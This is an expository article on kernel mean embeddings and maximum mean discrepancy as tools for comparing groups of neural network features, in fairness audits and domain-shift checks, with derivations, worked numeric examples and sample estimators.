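# Kernel mean embeddings for comparing groups in neural network representations

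## Features, groups and kernels

A kernel mean embedding represents a probability distribution as a single point in a space of functions. The distance between two such points, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much the two distributions differ. In machine learning, the distributions often come from inside a neural network. For example, one may describe how the network represents photographs of women, and the other how it represents photographs of men. People compute the distance mainly to check whether a system handles demographic groups differently, or whether the data it receives in use still resemble its training data. Some researchers also train networks to make the distance small.

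### Features and groups

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a chest X-ray. It computes weighted sums of those numbers, using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the prediction, such as a probability of pneumonia. An input's features at a given layer are the numbers that layer produces for it. They form a vector x, typically with a few hundred or a few thousand entries. People can seldom say what a single entry means, so an analyst learns very little from reading the vectors.

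A group is a set of inputs that share an attribute, such as the sex of the patient or the hospital that took the scan. At a chosen layer, the network maps each scan to a vector, so a thousand scans from the same hospital form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The natural description of this cloud is a probability distribution, which describes how likely each vector is for a randomly chosen member of the group. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the use of distributions for human populations "a significant shift in perspective", because populations change and react while a distribution is a fixed table of cases and weights. The same caution applies to features, since a distribution for "women" describes the women in a particular dataset, as one particular network represents them.

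The obvious way to compare two groups is to compare their average vectors, and this can miss a great deal. Suppose that a layer produces only one feature, and that three groups have these values:

| Group | Values of the feature | Mean | Mean of the square | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 and 1, half each | 0 | 1 | none |
| B | −3 and 3, half each | 0 | 9 | one half |
| C | −2 (one eighth), 0 (three quarters), 2 (one eighth) | 0 | 1 | one eighth |

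The feature averages zero in all three groups. Groups A and B differ in spread. Groups A and C have the same spread, but A has two clusters and C has three. A lender that approves everyone whose feature exceeds 1.5 would approve nobody in A, half of B and one person in eight in C.

### Two practical questions

Fairness researchers ask whether features differ between demographic groups and whether the difference matters for decisions. We should expect some difference even when the network wasn't given the attribute. Barocas and colleagues point out that many features, each only slightly correlated with a sensitive attribute, can together predict it accurately, and cite work that predicted gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy. Deleting the attribute from the data therefore has little effect, because a model can recover it from the remaining data.

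Whether the difference matters depends on how the features are used. A lender with a threshold of 0 approves half of group A and half of group B. With the same features and a threshold of 1.5, it approves none of A and still half of B.

Researchers also need a standard for the decisions themselves. The common standards are statements about distributions, and they involve an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and a score or decision meant to predict it. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome.

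- **Independence**, or demographic parity, holds when the score has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal acceptance rates.
- **Separation**, or equalized odds, holds when the score has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, groups then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
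- **Calibration** holds when scores match frequencies: among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the positive outcome. Calibration by group requires this within each group separately.

An example from Barocas and colleagues shows why one might want more than independence. A company hires from two groups at the same rate, which satisfies independence, but selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The second group's hires will on average perform worse and leave that group with a bad record. Separation rules this out, provided that the recorded outcome is a fair measure of merit, which it may not be. Scores are often calibrated by group even when nothing in the training enforces it. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups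 and for men and women. An imperfect score cannot in general satisfy independence, separation and calibration together when base rates differ.

Independence and separation also apply to features when the feature vector replaces the score, so a distance between distributions can measure departures from either. Calibration concerns how often outcomes occur at a given score, so comparing the groups' features alone does not check it.

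The second question is whether features differ between the training data and the data in use. It arises in domain adaptation, the study of models that move from one kind of data to another. The two groups are the source domain, which is the labelled data the model trains on, and the target domain, which is the data people then use it on. The target data is distributed differently and often has no labels.

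Domains can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. A hospital with older patients has a different mix of scans, but any scan implies the same chance of pneumonia as it would elsewhere. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same. If pneumonia rises from 5% of scans to 20% in winter, the overall distribution of features moves, although pneumonia scans and healthy scans each look as they did in summer. Either shift can produce a distance above zero, and an analyst cannot tell from the size of the distance which one occurred.

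### Kernels and feature maps

To compare groups by more than the averages of their raw features, one can add the features' squares, products, cubes and so on, and average those too. Kernels do this without computing the added features explicitly.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two vectors and returns a number scoring their similarity. This number must equal an inner product, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, for some map φ into a vector space, called the kernel's feature map. The name can be confusing because the vector x already consists of features. The network turns an image into its features x, and the feature map then turns x into a longer vector φ(x).

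Take a single feature and the kernel k(x, y) = (1 + xy)². Multiplying out gives

(1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y²,

which is the inner product of (1, √2·x, x²) with (1, √2·y, y²). So φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). For x = 1 and y = 2 the kernel gives 3² = 9, and the written-out vectors give 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

The kernel saves computation when the vectors are longer. For 512 features, the matching kernel is (1 + ⟨x, y⟩)², and its feature map has 131,841 coordinates: one for the constant, one for each feature and one for each square or product of two features. Computing the kernel takes one inner product of two 512-dimensional vectors, an addition and a squaring. Practitioners call this shortcut the kernel trick, and *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) describes it as essential to kernel methods.

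A kernel k must be symmetric, and for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must be at least zero. The similarity score −|x − y| is not a kernel, because with two different points and both weights equal to 1, the sum is −2|x − y|, which is negative. If k is the inner product of features given by a map φ, the sum can't be negative, because it is the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ). Conversely, Nachman Aronszajn proved in a 1950 paper that every function meeting both conditions is an inner product in some space and determines one particular space of functions.

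### The function space of a kernel

That space is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. For the kernel above it is small enough to write down. Fix x and leave the second argument open. The result is a function of y, written k(x, ·):

k(x, ·): y ↦ 1 + 2x·y + x²·y².

Weighted sums of such functions, for different values of x, yield every function of the form f(y) = a + by + cy². The RKHS is this set of functions, with an inner product that pairs f with a second function g(y) = a′ + b′y + c′y² as follows:

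⟨f, g⟩ = aa′ + bb′/2 + cc′.

Now take the inner product of f with k(x, ·), whose coefficients are 1, 2x and x². The result is a + bx + cx², which is f(x). This is the reproducing property:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩.

The value of a function at a point is its inner product with the kernel function for that point. For f(y) = y² and the point x = 3, the inner product is 1·9 = 9, which equals f(3).

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. In general, an RKHS is a Hilbert space of functions that contains k(x, ·) for every x and in which the reproducing property holds for every function f and every point x. The function k(x, ·) can serve as φ(x), because ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y).

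Two consequences of the reproducing property matter most for what follows. First, the size of f(x) is at most ‖f‖·√k(x, x), where ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩ is the length of f, so a function of small length cannot take a huge value at any point where k(x, x) is moderate. Muandet and colleagues describe RKHS functions as smooth in this sense and contrast them with square-integrable functions in general, which lack the reproducing property. Second, since evaluating f at a point is an inner product, averaging f over a group is also an inner product, between f and the average of the functions k(x, ·) over that group. This average function is the group's mean embedding.

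### From polynomials to the Gaussian kernel

The feature map φ of the kernel (1 + xy)² contains x and x², so averaging φ over a group keeps the mean of x² as well as the mean of x. These averages distinguish group A from group B in the table, but not from group C. The kernel (1 + xy)⁴ also includes x³ and x⁴, and it distinguishes A from C because the mean of x⁴ is 1 in A and 4 in C. But for any fixed power, some different distributions have the same averages for every feature in the map.

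The Gaussian kernel removes the limit. Its formula is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the vectors and σ is the bandwidth. Similarity is 1 for identical vectors, about 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. For a single feature the feature map has the coordinates

exp(−x²/(2σ²)) · xⁿ/(σⁿ√n!), for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on without end.

The feature vector contains every power of x, so it has infinitely many entries and cannot be written out in full. The kernel formula gives the inner products between such vectors directly, without computing the vectors themselves.

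Each function k(x, ·) is now a bump centred on x. Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Notes on Kernel Methods*, describe the Gaussian RKHS as the set of weighted sums of such bumps together with their limits. If f is a sum of bumps at points xᵢ with weights αᵢ, and g is a sum of bumps at points yⱼ with weights βⱼ, their inner product is the sum of αᵢβⱼk(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs. A computer can therefore calculate inner products in this infinite-dimensional space using only the weights and the kernel values between data points.

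This kernel can distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance. Smola, Gretton and colleagues (2007), in *A Hilbert Space Embedding for Distributions*, illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Using 20,000 samples and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5, they computed a function in the RKHS whose average differs between the two. The bandwidth still has to suit the data, and Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, stresses how strongly it affects the estimated discrepancy.

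### Where the method came from

Representing a distribution by a point in an RKHS is an idea that appears in a 2004 book by Alain Berlinet and Christine Thomas-Agnan. Its use for comparing groups dates from 2006, when a team around Arthur Gretton, Karsten Borgwardt, Bernhard Schölkopf and Alex Smola published two papers on the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two distributions differ, given one sample from each. *Integrating Structured Biological data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) came first and was written for biologists. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) developed the statistical tests further.

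They looked for a smooth function that is large on one sample and small on the other, and used the difference between its two averages as the test statistic. If the set of candidate functions is too small, the test misses some differences between distributions, and if it is too large, the estimate converges too slowly to be useful with a finite sample. Gretton and colleagues used the functions of length at most 1 in a suitable RKHS, such as the Gaussian one, and showed that this set avoids both problems. They tried the tests on gene-expression data from healthy and cancerous tissue, on electrode recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, and on the matching of database fields. The journal version by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) adds an example close to the domain question above, in which a researcher wants to know whether different laboratories' measurements of the same type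 of tissue can be combined in one analysis.

In their 2007 paper, Smola and colleagues focused on the embedding itself and presented the two-sample test as one of several applications, alongside correcting for covariate shift and measuring dependence between variables. The main advantage they claimed was that embeddings can be compared using averages of kernel values, without density estimation. Many earlier methods first estimated how probable each region of the space is, and then compared the estimates. This is impractical in high dimensions. For example, a grid with ten cells along each of 512 axes has 10⁵¹² cells, nearly all of them empty.

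This early work did not use features from deep networks, but the mathematics applies to any vectors. The syllabus of IRDTA's summer school *DeepLearn 2022 Summer* (2022) includes MMD tests on learned network features, comparing the image collection CIFAR10 with its later counterpart, CIFAR10.1. *KerJEPA* (2025) uses kernel distances in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from unlabeled data.

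## How a mean embedding represents a group and what the squared distance measures

Write P for the distribution of one group's features at the chosen layer, and X for the feature vector of a randomly chosen member. The group's mean embedding is the average of its members' kernel functions:

μ_P = E[k(X, ·)],

where E stands for the average over the group. The embedding is itself a function. Its value at a vector t is μ_P(t) = E[k(X, t)], the average similarity between t and a random member. With a Gaussian kernel every member contributes a bump centred on its own vector, so μ_P is high where the group is dense and close to zero far from all of its members.

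We can apply the definition to the three small groups from the previous section. Group A has the values −1 and 1, half each. With the kernel (1 + xy)², a member at 1 contributes the function 1 + 2t + t² and a member at −1 contributes 1 − 2t + t², so the embedding of A is their average, 1 + t². The same calculation gives 1 + 9t² for group B (−3 and 3, half each) and 1 + t² for group C (−2, 0 and 2 in shares of one eighth, three quarters and one eighth). A and C are therefore the same point in the function space, so this kernel cannot distinguish them.

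### Averages as inner products

The embedding is useful because it gives the group average of every function f in the RKHS:

E[f(X)] = E[⟨f, k(X, ·)⟩] = ⟨f, E[k(X, ·)]⟩ = ⟨f, μ_P⟩.

The first step uses the reproducing property, and the second moves the average inside the inner product. Muandet and colleagues describe the result as a reproducing property for averages. For example, f(y) = y² has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1, and the embedding of B has the coefficients 1, 0 and 9. Their inner product is 9, the mean of y² in group B.

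For a finite group, moving the average inside the inner product only rearranges a sum. For a distribution over infinitely many values, the average of k(X, ·) might not exist. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) prove in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that it exists whenever E[√k(X, X)] is finite. Since |f(X)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(X, X), we have |E[f(X)]| ≤ ‖f‖·E[√k(X, X)], so E[f(X)] is a bounded linear functional of f. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such functional on a Hilbert space is an inner product with one fixed element, which here is μ_P. Setting f = k(t, ·) recovers the formula μ_P(t) = E[k(t, X)].

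For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every distribution has a mean embedding. For the kernel (1 + xy)², √k(x, x) is 1 + x², so the condition for having a mean embedding holds only if the variance is finite. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that the condition holds for all distributions exactly when k(x, x) has an upper bound. This is one reason to prefer bounded kernels when the distribution is unknown.

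### The squared distance in terms of the kernel

Now let Q be the distribution of a second group's features and Y the vector of a random member of it. The maximum mean discrepancy is the length of the difference between the two embeddings, MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Its square reduces to averages of kernel values:

MMD² = ⟨μ_P − μ_Q, μ_P − μ_Q⟩

= ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩

= E[μ_P(X)] + E[μ_Q(Y)] − 2E[μ_Q(X)]

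= E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The second line expands the inner product. The third applies the rule E[f(X)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, or its counterpart for Q, to each term, with μ_P or μ_Q as f. The last line writes out the embeddings' values, where X′ and Y′ are second, independently chosen members of X's and Y's groups.

MMD² is the average similarity between two random members of P, plus the average similarity between two random members of Q, minus twice the average similarity between a random member of P and a random member of Q. It is large when members resemble their own group much more than they resemble the other group.

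For groups A and B and the kernel (1 + xy)², the product of two members of A is 1 or −1, so the kernel is 4 or 0 and averages 2. The product of two members of B is 9 or −9, so the kernel is 100 or 64 and averages 82. The product of a member of A and a member of B is 3 or −3, so the kernel is 16 or 4 and averages 10. The squared distance is therefore 2 + 82 − 2·10 = 64. Calculating it directly from the embeddings gives the same result, since 1 + t² and 1 + 9t² differ by 8t², whose squared length is 8² = 64.

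### The largest difference in averages and the witness function

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from another description of the same number. Take any function f in the RKHS with length at most 1. The difference between its two group averages is

E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ ≤ ‖f‖·‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ ≤ MMD.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths. It becomes an equality when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. The function of length 1 in that direction is

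f*(t) = (μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t)) / MMD = (E[k(X, t)] − E[k(Y, t)]) / MMD.

The witness function is the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings divided by the MMD. Its averages on the two groups differ by exactly the MMD, and no function in the RKHS unit ball has averages that differ by more. If the embeddings coincide, every function in the RKHS has equal averages on the two groups and there is no witness function. For groups A and B, the difference of embeddings is −8t² and the MMD is 8, so the witness function is −t². It averages −1 on A and −9 on B, a gap of 8.

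The witness function shows where the groups differ, which the distance does not. It is positive at feature vectors that are more similar on average to members of P, and negative at those more similar to members of Q. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian P and a Laplace Q with equal means and variances. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. With features from a network, an analyst can evaluate the witness function on individual images and look at those with the most extreme values.

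The inequality also implies that the two groups' averages of any function f in the RKHS differ by at most ‖f‖·MMD, where ‖f‖ is the length of f. A small MMD therefore guarantees a small difference only if ‖f‖ is moderate.

### What each kernel retains

With the linear kernel k(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩, the embedding of a group P is μ_P(t) = ⟨m_P, t⟩, where m_P is the group's mean vector. The squared distance between the embeddings of P and Q depends only on the group means. It equals ‖m_P − m_Q‖², the ordinary squared distance between those means.

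For the degree-two kernel (1 + ⟨x, y⟩)², Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive

MMD² = 2‖m_P − m_Q‖² + ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q + m_P m_Pᵀ − m_Q m_Qᵀ‖²,

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix inside it. The distance is zero when the groups have the same means and covariances, and only then.

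With a Gaussian kernel, two groups have the same mean embedding only if their features are identically distributed. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within A, 0.645 within C and 0.532 between the two groups, which gives a squared distance of 0.148.

A kernel is characteristic if μ_P = μ_Q only when P = Q, for all distributions P and Q. At the other extreme, a constant kernel gives every pair of vectors the same similarity, so the distance between any two groups is zero. Kernels between these extremes distinguish some distributions but give other, different distributions the same embedding, and the MMD between those is zero.

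### The Fourier condition

For many kernels there is a simple way to check whether they are characteristic. It applies to translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference between the two vectors: k(x, y) = ψ(x − y), with ψ continuous. The Gaussian kernel is one. Bochner's theorem states that any such ψ is a weighted mixture of waves,

ψ(x) = ∫ exp(−i⟨ω, x⟩) dΛ(ω),

where i is the imaginary unit, ω is a frequency and Λ assigns a non-negative weight to each range of frequencies. High frequencies correspond to waves that oscillate over short distances.

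A distribution has a matching description in its characteristic function, φ_P(ω) = E[exp(i⟨ω, X⟩)], which collects the group averages of the cosine and sine waves at every frequency. (The shared word is a coincidence of terminology to watch for: every distribution has a characteristic function, but only some kernels are characteristic.) Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. Substituting Bochner's formula into the expression for the squared distance, Sriperumbudur and colleagues obtain

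MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω).

The squared distance adds up the squared differences between the groups at each frequency, weighted by the kernel's weights Λ. It follows that the kernel is characteristic if and only if the support of Λ is the whole space, meaning that every region of frequencies, however small, has positive weight.

If every region of frequencies has positive weight, an MMD of zero implies that the distributions are identical. Characteristic functions are continuous, so if the two differed at one frequency, they would also differ in a small region around it, which would make the integral, and therefore the MMD, positive.

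For the other direction, Sriperumbudur and colleagues construct different distributions that a kernel with missing frequencies cannot separate. Their example uses the sinc kernel, which is proportional to sin(2πd)/d for two values that differ by d and has no weight above the frequency 2π. They take a Cauchy density, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and add a small ripple made up of frequencies between 2π and 6π. The result is still a probability density, and its distance from the original is exactly zero.

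The Gaussian kernel passes the test because its weights are proportional to exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2), which is positive at every frequency. The Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially with distance, also passes, as do the Matérn kernels, a family whose smoothness the user can set. Any continuous, translation-invariant kernel also passes if it is zero beyond some distance but not zero everywhere.

### Why fine-grained differences count for little

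A positive weight may still be tiny. With σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel's weight at frequency 3 is about 1% of its weight at frequency 0, and at frequency 6 it is about 0.0000015%. If two groups differ only in fine detail, such as when one distribution has many narrow peaks where the other is smooth, they differ mainly at high frequencies, so their MMD is very small.

Suppose a single feature has a standard normal density q(x) in one group and the density q(x)·(1 + ½ sin(cx)) in the other, which is the same curve with a ripple of frequency c. The total variation distance between them is the share of probability that must move to turn one density into the other. The table lists this distance alongside the squared MMD for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.

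| Ripple frequency c | Total variation | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.0036 |
| 6 | 0.159 | 0.0000004 |

In every row, the two distributions place about one seventh of their probability differently, but the squared MMD falls by a factor of more than 50,000 across the rows.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on samples, with 1,000 draws per group and 100 repetitions. They used uniform and normal densities with ripples, and the average estimate of MMD² fell towards zero as the ripple frequency rose. They also tried a triangular kernel, max(0, 1 − |x − y|), which is characteristic although its weight drops to zero at isolated frequencies. The estimates dipped when the ripple matched one of those frequencies. They also prove that, for a broad class of kernels on bounded domains, different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD.

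The effect also follows from restricting functions to the unit ball. To separate the two densities above, a function has to rise and fall with the ripple. The squared length of a function in the RKHS is the integral over frequencies of its squared Fourier transform divided by the kernel's weight at each frequency, so a rapidly oscillating function is very long. Scaling it down to length 1 leaves almost no difference between its averages under the two densities.

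For the Gaussian kernel, MMD² is also exactly proportional to the integral of the squared difference between the two groups' densities after adding independent normal noise with variance σ²/2 to every feature in both groups. The noise blurs the densities, smoothing out narrow peaks and hardly changing broad ones.

A characteristic kernel guarantees a positive distance between different groups, but the distance may be so small that an analyst with a finite sample cannot tell it from zero.

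### A worked example with normal distributions

When both groups are normal, the Gaussian kernel gives a formula for the squared distance. Let X have mean m and variance s². Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025), in *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, list the embedding for a single feature:

μ_P(t) = √(σ²/(σ² + s²)) · exp(−(t − m)²/(2(σ² + s²))).

The embedding is again a bell curve, wider than the distribution itself because the kernel's σ² adds to the variance. Averaging it over a second normal distribution, with mean m′ and variance s′², gives the similarity across groups:

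E[k(X, Y)] = √(σ²/(σ² + s² + s′²)) · exp(−(m − m′)²/(2(σ² + s² + s′²))).

Setting m′ = m and s′ = s gives the similarity within a group, √(σ²/(σ² + 2s²)).

Take σ = 1 and write N(m, s²) for a normal distribution. For N(0, 1) against N(1, 1), both within-group terms are √(1/3) = 0.5774. The cross term is 0.5774·exp(−1/6) = 0.4887. The squared distance is therefore

0.5774 + 0.5774 − 2·0.4887 ≈ 0.177.

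For N(0, 1) against N(0, 4), which has the same mean and four times the variance, the within-group terms are 0.5774 and √(1/9) = 0.3333, and the cross term is √(1/6) = 0.4082. The squared distance is

0.5774 + 0.3333 − 2·0.4082 ≈ 0.094.

The other two kernels give different values for the same pairs:

| Groups | Linear kernel | Degree-two kernel | Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.177 |
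| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | 0 | 9 | 0.094 |

The linear kernel does not detect the difference in variance. The degree-two and Gaussian kernels both detect it, but a different pair is further apart under each. A value of MMD² therefore means little unless the analyst also states the kernel and, for a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth σ, because every number in the last column changes with σ.

The Gaussian kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, so MMD² cannot exceed 2. It approaches 2 only when each group is concentrated at a single point and the two groups are far apart. If the mean of the second group in the first row moves from 1 towards infinity, the cross term vanishes and MMD² approaches 0.5774 + 0.5774 ≈ 1.155. Two groups with no practical overlap can thus have a squared distance well below 2, because members of the same group are not very similar to one another. With the linear kernel, the squared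 distance has no maximum and grows with the square of the gap between the means.

The witness functions show where the groups in each pair differ under the Gaussian kernel. For the shifted pair, the witness function is positive below 0.5, which is halfway between the means, and negative above it. For the pair with different variances, it is positive within about 1.75 of zero, where the narrower group is concentrated, and negative further out. The densities cross at about 1.36 from zero, but the kernel's blurring moves this sign change outward.

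### Other distances between distributions

Total variation and the Wasserstein distance are also largest differences in averages, but over other sets of functions. Total variation uses all functions with values between 0 and 1, smooth or not, while the Wasserstein distance uses all functions whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. The Wasserstein distance is also the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

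The energy distance comes from statistics and uses ordinary distances in place of kernel values:

D(P, Q) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that it is an MMD with a particular kernel. One such kernel is

k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖).

Substituting it into the formula for MMD², the terms E‖X‖ and E‖Y‖ cancel, leaving

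MMD² = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is half the energy distance. The energy distance is positive whenever the distributions differ, as long as both have finite means. It needs no bandwidth, which is convenient, but Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other kernels from the same family can give more sensitive tests.

The four measures respond to different things, as the following pairs show. The values in the MMD column are unsquared and computed with a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.

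| Groups | Total variation | Wasserstein | Energy distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All at 0, and all at 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All at 0, and 99% at 0 with 1% at 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

Total variation depends on how much probability differs, not on how far apart the values are, so it reaches its maximum in the third row even though every member moves only slightly. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. In the last row, one member in a hundred with an extreme value therefore contributes as much distance as shifting the entire normal distribution by 1. The Gaussian MMD is small in both rows. It treats nearby values as nearly equal, and because similarity can't fall below zero, moving an outlier from 100 to 1,000 has almost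 no effect.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the Gaussian MMD is at most twice the total variation distance, and a similar bound of theirs implies that it is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by σ. Groups that are close in either distance are therefore close in MMD, but the ripple example shows that groups can be close in MMD and still far apart in total variation.

The MMD's main advantage appears when the analyst has only samples. Two samples of continuous features almost never share a vector, so the total variation distance between the samples is 1 even if both come from the same group. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge to the true value, but Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that they converge slowly when there are many features. For a bounded translation-invariant kernel, the error of the estimated MMD shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of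 features.

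## Estimating the squared distance from samples

An analyst has feature vectors for only some members of each group. To estimate MMD², the analyst replaces each average over a group's distribution with an average over that group's sampled vectors.

### The procedure

The estimate uses m members of the first group and n members of the second. With its weights fixed, the network maps these inputs to vectors x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ at the chosen layer. Computing the kernel for every pair of vectors gives a square kernel matrix. It has one block for similarities within the first group, one for similarities within the second, and two mirrored blocks for similarities across groups. The estimate is the average of the first block plus the average of the second, minus twice the average of one cross-group block.

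The two standard estimators differ only in how they treat the diagonal, where the kernel compares a vector with itself. The biased estimator averages over all pairs and includes the diagonal:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The unbiased estimator uses only pairs of distinct members within each group:

MMD²_u = (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

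Suppose that the first group's sample is {0, 1}, the second group's is {1, 3}, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. The kernel matrix is:

| | 0 (first) | 1 (first) | 1 (second) | 3 (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (first)** | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 0.0111 |
| **1 (first)** | 0.6065 | 1 | 1 | 0.1353 |
| **1 (second)** | 0.6065 | 1 | 1 | 0.1353 |
| **3 (second)** | 0.0111 | 0.1353 | 0.1353 | 1 |

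The cross-group block averages 0.4382, and twice that is 0.8765. Including the diagonal, the within-group blocks average 0.8033 and 0.5677, so the biased estimate is 0.8033 + 0.5677 − 0.8765 ≈ 0.494. Excluding it, they average 0.6065 and 0.1353, so with only four points the unbiased estimate has the opposite sign, 0.6065 + 0.1353 − 0.8765 ≈ −0.135.

### Upward bias and negative estimates

The biased estimate is the squared distance between two estimated mean embeddings, the averages of k(xᵢ, ·) and of k(yⱼ, ·). Each of these misses the true embedding by a random error, and the errors push the two points apart on average. For a Gaussian kernel, the expected value of the biased estimate is

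MMD² + (1 − s_P)/m + (1 − s_Q)/n,

where s_P and s_Q are the average similarities between two distinct members of the same group. Gretton and colleagues point out that the bias is small when σ is large, because the average similarity is then close to 1. With many features and a small σ it approaches 1/m + 1/n.

The bias matters most when an analyst compares groups of different sizes. If every group has the same N(0, 1) distribution and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.577. Against a reference group of 10,000, the expected biased estimate is about 0.0085 for a group of 50 and about 0.00025 for a group of 2,000. The smaller group's estimate is more than thirty times larger, even though neither group differs from the reference in distribution. An analyst who ranks demographic groups by the biased estimate will therefore tend to rank the smallest ones as the most different.

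The unbiased estimate averages exactly MMD² over repeated samples. For two identical groups that average is zero, so some estimates have to be negative. A negative value means members of the same sample happened to resemble one another less, on average, than they resembled members of the other sample. The analyst should report negative values unchanged, because replacing them with zero would bias the estimate upward.

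The unbiased estimator is better for reporting a distance, comparing distances across groups and averaging over repeated samples. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022), a method for learning features that reveal little about group membership, uses it by default. The biased estimator is useful when a calculation needs a non-negative number, such as taking the square root to get the MMD. The bias matters less in significance tests because it also raises the threshold. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) reports some cases in which the biased estimator gave the better test.

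### How the error shrinks

Under a Gaussian kernel, each member's function k(xᵢ, ·) has length 1. The average of m independent vectors of length 1 has an expected squared error of at most 1/m, even in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so the rate does not depend on the number of features. For density estimates with d features, Gretton and colleagues cite a squared error rate of n^(−4/(4+d)). With 512 features, halving the squared error of a density estimate therefore takes 2¹²⁹ times as much data, compared with twice as much for a mean embedding.

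Gretton and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for any kernel with values between 0 and K. The biased estimate of the MMD (the square root of MMD²_b) misses the true value by more than

2(√(K/m) + √(K/n)) + ε

with probability at most 2·exp(−ε²mn/(2K(m + n))). For a Gaussian kernel K is 1, and with 1,000 members per group the error is below 0.25 with 95% probability. With 100,000 per group it is below 0.025. These bounds hold for every pair of distributions, which makes them very cautious.

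An exact formula for the variance gives a more realistic picture. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, derive it for the unbiased estimator and any group sizes:

Var = 4V_P/m + 4V_Q/n + 2A/(m(m − 1)) + 2B/(n(n − 1)) + 4C/(mn).

V_P and V_Q are the within-group variances of the function μ_P − μ_Q, which is the witness function before division by the MMD. A, B and C are averages of the squared inner product between two members' kernel functions, after subtracting from each the mean embedding of its own group. A uses two members of the first group, B uses two members of the second, and C uses one of each.

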